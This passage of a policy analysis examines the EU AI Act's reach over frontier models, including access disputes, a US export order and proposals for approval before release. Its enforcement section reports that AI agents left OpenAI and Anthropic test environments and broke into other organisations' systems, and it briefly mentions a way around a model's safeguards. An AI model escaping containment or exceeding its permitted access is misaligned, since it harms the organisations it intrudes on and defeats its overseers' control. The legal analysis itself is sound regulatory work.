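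An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million. That can buy useful tests, but it is small next to the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing. Good tests are also of little use to an office that can't access the model. Two other bodies on Farrell's list, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, had no members yet. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

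The EU could also work with the British institute instead of copying it. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible relations between the two bodies into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Tekla Emborg, who also worked on Farrell's explainer, was a co-author. Cooperation would be quicker than building a rival, but the EU would then depend on British goodwill as well as the companies'.

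### Should models need approval before release?

Farrell's most ambitious proposal is to require pre-market authorisation for models in the tier, in a future revision of the Act. Anthropic's restraint with Claude Mythos Preview was voluntary, and its competitors don't have to follow it. Farrell points out that a week before his article, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which he considers similarly capable, with far looser restrictions.

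He argues that EU law rarely leaves such decisions to companies, and he names medicines, aircraft, chemicals and medical devices. He adds that the Act itself requires a conformity assessment before high-risk AI systems go on sale, for instance in employment and law enforcement. The comparisons differ a good deal in who makes the decision:

| Product | Who decides before it goes on sale |
|---|---|
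| Medicines | A public authority approves them |
| Large passenger aircraft | The EU's aviation safety agency certifies the design |
| Chemicals | Companies register most of them with safety data; certain very hazardous substances need authorisation |
| Medical devices | An accredited outside body checks most devices above the lowest risk class |
| Most high-risk AI systems | The provider assesses its own system |
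| Models in the systemic-risk tier | The provider decides; under the Code, normally after outside evaluation |

The comparison with high-risk AI systems supports Farrell's case the least. Under Article 43, providers of systems for hiring, and of most systems for law enforcement, check their own compliance. An outside body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need outside checks, such as certain medical devices. This kind of conformity assessment is far weaker than approval by an authority. Signatories of the Code arguably face a stricter check, because the Code makes outside evaluation the default. The high-risk rules have also been delayed to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

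Medicines and aircraft are better precedents, because there an authority can refuse approval. But those authorities have agreed tests, such as clinical trials, and large expert staffs. An AI authority would have to decide using evaluations whose meaning is still disputed, such as attacks on a simulated network that nobody defends. That seems a reason to build the expertise first, which is consistent with Farrell's proposal to leave authorisation to a later revision.

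Cyberattacks pose a harder problem, because EU authorisation would control only sales in the EU. An attacker in another country could still use an unapproved model against a European hospital, while the hospital's own security staff would have to do without it. CMS finds it unclear whether the Act would apply at all to a model that its developer blocks in Europe but that someone uses to hack European systems. Authorisation would help mainly if a refusal changed what the company did everywhere, for example because it didn't want to lose European customers. Keeping a product off the EU market would work much more directly against a chatbot that manipulates its European users.

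### Did Europe's own rules shut it out?

Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry, draws nearly the opposite lesson from Mythos in an article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. The Act's obligations begin when a company places a model on the European market, and Mythos would have brought its provider heavy scrutiny and possible fines. Anthropic may have avoided these consequences by keeping the model in a closed preview. Ilves therefore calls Europe's exclusion a rational choice, and attributes it to misguided regulation, a lack of expertise and the US government's declining trust in its allies. She would keep regulation, and proposes a secure European testing facility and a restricted route under the Act for examining sensitive models without wide disclosure.

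The Commission's guidelines strengthen this objection. If supplying the model to one European customer can place it on the market, a company running a small defensive preview has a legal reason to exclude Europeans, even when they are the people who most need to fix their software. A restricted testing route would remove much of that incentive and is compatible with Farrell's argument.

There is less evidence that this incentive determined Anthropic's decision. Anthropic said it restricted the release because of the danger of misuse, and it had signed the Code. The Decoder blames weak European capacity more than overregulation, and Ilves partly agrees. Two months later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in Europe as well. The duties were already in force by then, though the Commission could not yet impose fines.

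On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The order came after the government learned of an Amazon report on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws and trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

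The order had nothing to do with the AI Act, so it undercuts the idea that lighter European rules would have secured access. It supports the rest of Ilves's diagnosis, that Europe lacks the trust and leverage to get access when it matters. It also complicates Farrell's case, because if the AI Office's power to evaluate models had already been in force, Anthropic could have faced a European demand for access and an American ban on giving it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests Europe could gain leverage from data centres that American companies need and from alliances with other middle powers, though it also calls for the EU to enforce the Act.

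ENISA's case shows that access can be slow when it depends on a company's goodwill. Anthropic agreed around the start of June to let the agency into Project Glasswing, but The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts the start of testing in September, five months after the original announcement. The Commission has not said whether political pressure was decisive.

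Farrell wrote before the June order and does not answer Ilves. His premises suggest a reply, though he has not made it himself. The order covered British citizens as well as EU ones, so a good relationship with a company is no protection once its government steps in. Weakening the Act would not have given Europe a say in April or June, and it would have given up the one thing Europe controls, the terms of sale in a market that Anthropic wants. A regulator with the expertise to test a model could use that control to ask for specific safeguards instead of simply delaying the model.

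The June episode also helps the case for authorisation, because a government made a deployment decision with no settled procedure. Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. Farrell wants the EU to write such a process into law.

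This reply works for models that a company wants to sell in Europe. It does little about a model that its developer keeps for American partners, as happened with Mythos in April, or one that the US government won't let out of the country, as briefly happened with Mythos in June.

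## The first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to make companies answer its questions, which it had lacked when Farrell wrote about Mythos. The first test of this power came from two incidents that summer. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) left the test environments of OpenAI and Anthropic and entered other organisations' systems. Because this happened during testing, the Commission's response is directly relevant to Farrell's claim that the Act covers models before release.

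### What the Commission can do since August

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or have independent experts do it, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The AI Office can also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk tier to investigate the risks, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

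Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access may include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the officials are testing.

Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about one. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for not complying. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

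Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is itself grounds for a fine. A company therefore takes a risk if it refuses to answer, even if it thinks the Act doesn't cover its conduct.

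Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models comply with the Act if they placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This later deadline does not apply to newer models such as Mythos 5.

### From voluntary documents to formal questions

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, two models were involved, including the company's flagship, Sol. On 31 July Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three other organisations (Fortune, 2026). Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the European Commission was already in talks with both companies that day. When enforcement began on 2 August, the Commission named "AI acting outside human control" among the risks the rules address.

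The Commission's first regulatory step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. On 9 October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen described the first requests at a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on loss-of-control incidents. The requests covered external evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

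On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to the two incidents. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a summary of that article in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). This illustrates Farrell's distinction between binding law and "voluntary goodwill".

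On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission had wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations based in the EU.

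Opening an investigation would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but it would not establish that either company broke the law. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model or request safeguards without opening one. In the fine procedure, the Commission would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct to decide on a fine, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

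Enforcement also carries a political risk. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The EU doesn't legally need American goodwill to use the powers Farrell relies on, but in practice it may need that goodwill to use them against two leading American companies.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

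The Act's text gives the companies a strong argument. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model goes further and leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased model is therefore arguably not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, and so could not be in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission's general FAQ also lists research and prototyping before release among the exemptions.

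Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping from tests, and it is a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different view. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to want regulation, but it doesn't identify a provision that applies. The duties depend on supplying a model in the EU, and a developer whose model breaks into a company's servers has not supplied it to that company.

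The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world test once the agent reached a real organisation. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That describes a planned trial much better than an accident, unless the company knowingly gave the agent access to live systems.

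The lifecycle reading gives the Commission a better argument because Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. If the duty concerned only what happens after launch, the word "development" would add little. The non-binding guidelines and Recital 110 also support this reading, but neither can override an article of the Act, and the EU's courts use recitals only to interpret articles.

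People familiar with the Commission's thinking seem to have this route in mind. According to Stanciuc, they told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The break-in would then be evidence that the provider underestimated what its model might do or failed to contain it, and the Commission wouldn't have to treat the escape as a product launch.

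The two sets of provisions can be reconciled if the exemption protects research while a model is unreleased, but a provider that puts the model on the market must show that it dealt with the risks from development. Recital 25, which explains the exemption, supports this reading because it preserves the duty to comply once research leads to something on the market. Under this reading, the AI Office could examine the development phase after launch but could not intervene during it.

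This seems the most defensible reading, and it supports only part of Farrell's claim. The duty to notify can arise before release, but even the Commission official who favoured a broad interpretation ruled out enforcement during testing, when oversight could have prevented these incidents.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues instead that the Act may apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output. On this view, the Act could cover an agent that writes a company's software even if no customer ever uses the agent. But Apollo reads Article 2(8) as excluding training and experimentation before any deployment. Its argument therefore helps the Commission only if the agents were doing the companies' ordinary work, and both companies described the incidents as tests.

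### The facts that would decide the dispute

Whether Article 2(8) exempts the testing depends mostly on whether the models were already on the EU market, because it covers testing "prior to" that point. The exemption would be hard to apply if the Sol model that entered Hugging Face was one that OpenAI was already selling in Europe. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version, but under the Commission's guidelines that argument would probably fail if both versions came from the same pre-training run, even if OpenAI had removed some safeguards for the test. The second OpenAI model has to be assessed separately.

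Anthropic's legal position may differ from incident to incident. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article and so a weak source, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model as the models involved. If that is right, the research model is the hardest for the Commission to regulate. Even Farrell's formulation would not cover a model that Anthropic never planned to sell in Europe.

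The Commission must also establish whether these were serious incidents that the companies had to report. Both companies signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and a model breaking into another company's systems looks like one. The Act's own definition is narrower. Exposure of Europeans' personal data could meet it, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but a break-in that exposed nothing and did no lasting damage might not.

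According to the same unsigned article, Anthropic found its incidents in a review it began on 23 July, although the earliest dated from April. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a prompt report could still have been on time, but the three-month delay in finding the earliest incident would raise the question of whether Anthropic was monitoring its tests properly.

The Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny. That gives the Commission a European connection in the OpenAI case. It doesn't establish that the effect was significant, but the Commission could argue that the incident revealed a risk of much larger harm.

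Both companies disclosed their incidents before the Commission's power to impose fines began. A company could argue that a fine for conduct in July would punish it retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that inadequate risk assessment or security continued into August, or that a company gave misleading answers to its requests.

There is also a policy argument for leniency. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but a company that expects a fine whenever a test reveals dangerous behaviour has a reason to test or disclose less. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts already worry that many incidents go unreported. The Commission could reduce this problem by penalising poor containment or late reporting rather than the test results themselves.

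### Would approval before release have helped?

Farrell's proposal for pre-market authorisation has an American counterpart. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It had not become law by early December.

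Both proposals would take the final decision away from the developer. The American version would have more effect on OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are based in the United States. But Europe would then depend on an American authority to judge which risks are acceptable, so Farrell's complaint about dependence would apply to a government as well as to companies.

The EU already has an emergency power that partly resembles refusing to authorise a model. In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and it has made an initial finding that the provider infringed the Act. Under an authorisation system, a model would stay off the market by default, even if neither condition were met.

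This emergency power is also open to challenge. It comes from the Commission's own implementing regulation, whereas the Act refers to requesting measures. The articles the regulation cites as its legal basis cover arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards, so a provider could argue that the Commission exceeded its authority. To block a first launch, the Commission would need an infringement that occurred before launch. The clearest candidate is a provider's failure to notify the Commission about the model. Relying on a failure to mitigate risks during development would reopen the argument about the research exemption.

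Requiring approval before release would not have directly prevented the summer's incidents, because a model can escape from a test long before its developer applies to sell it. An authority could encourage better containment indirectly by reviewing a company's containment record and refusing approval if it was poor. To require better containment during testing, the authority would need duties that apply before release, and the lawyers dispute how far those duties reach.
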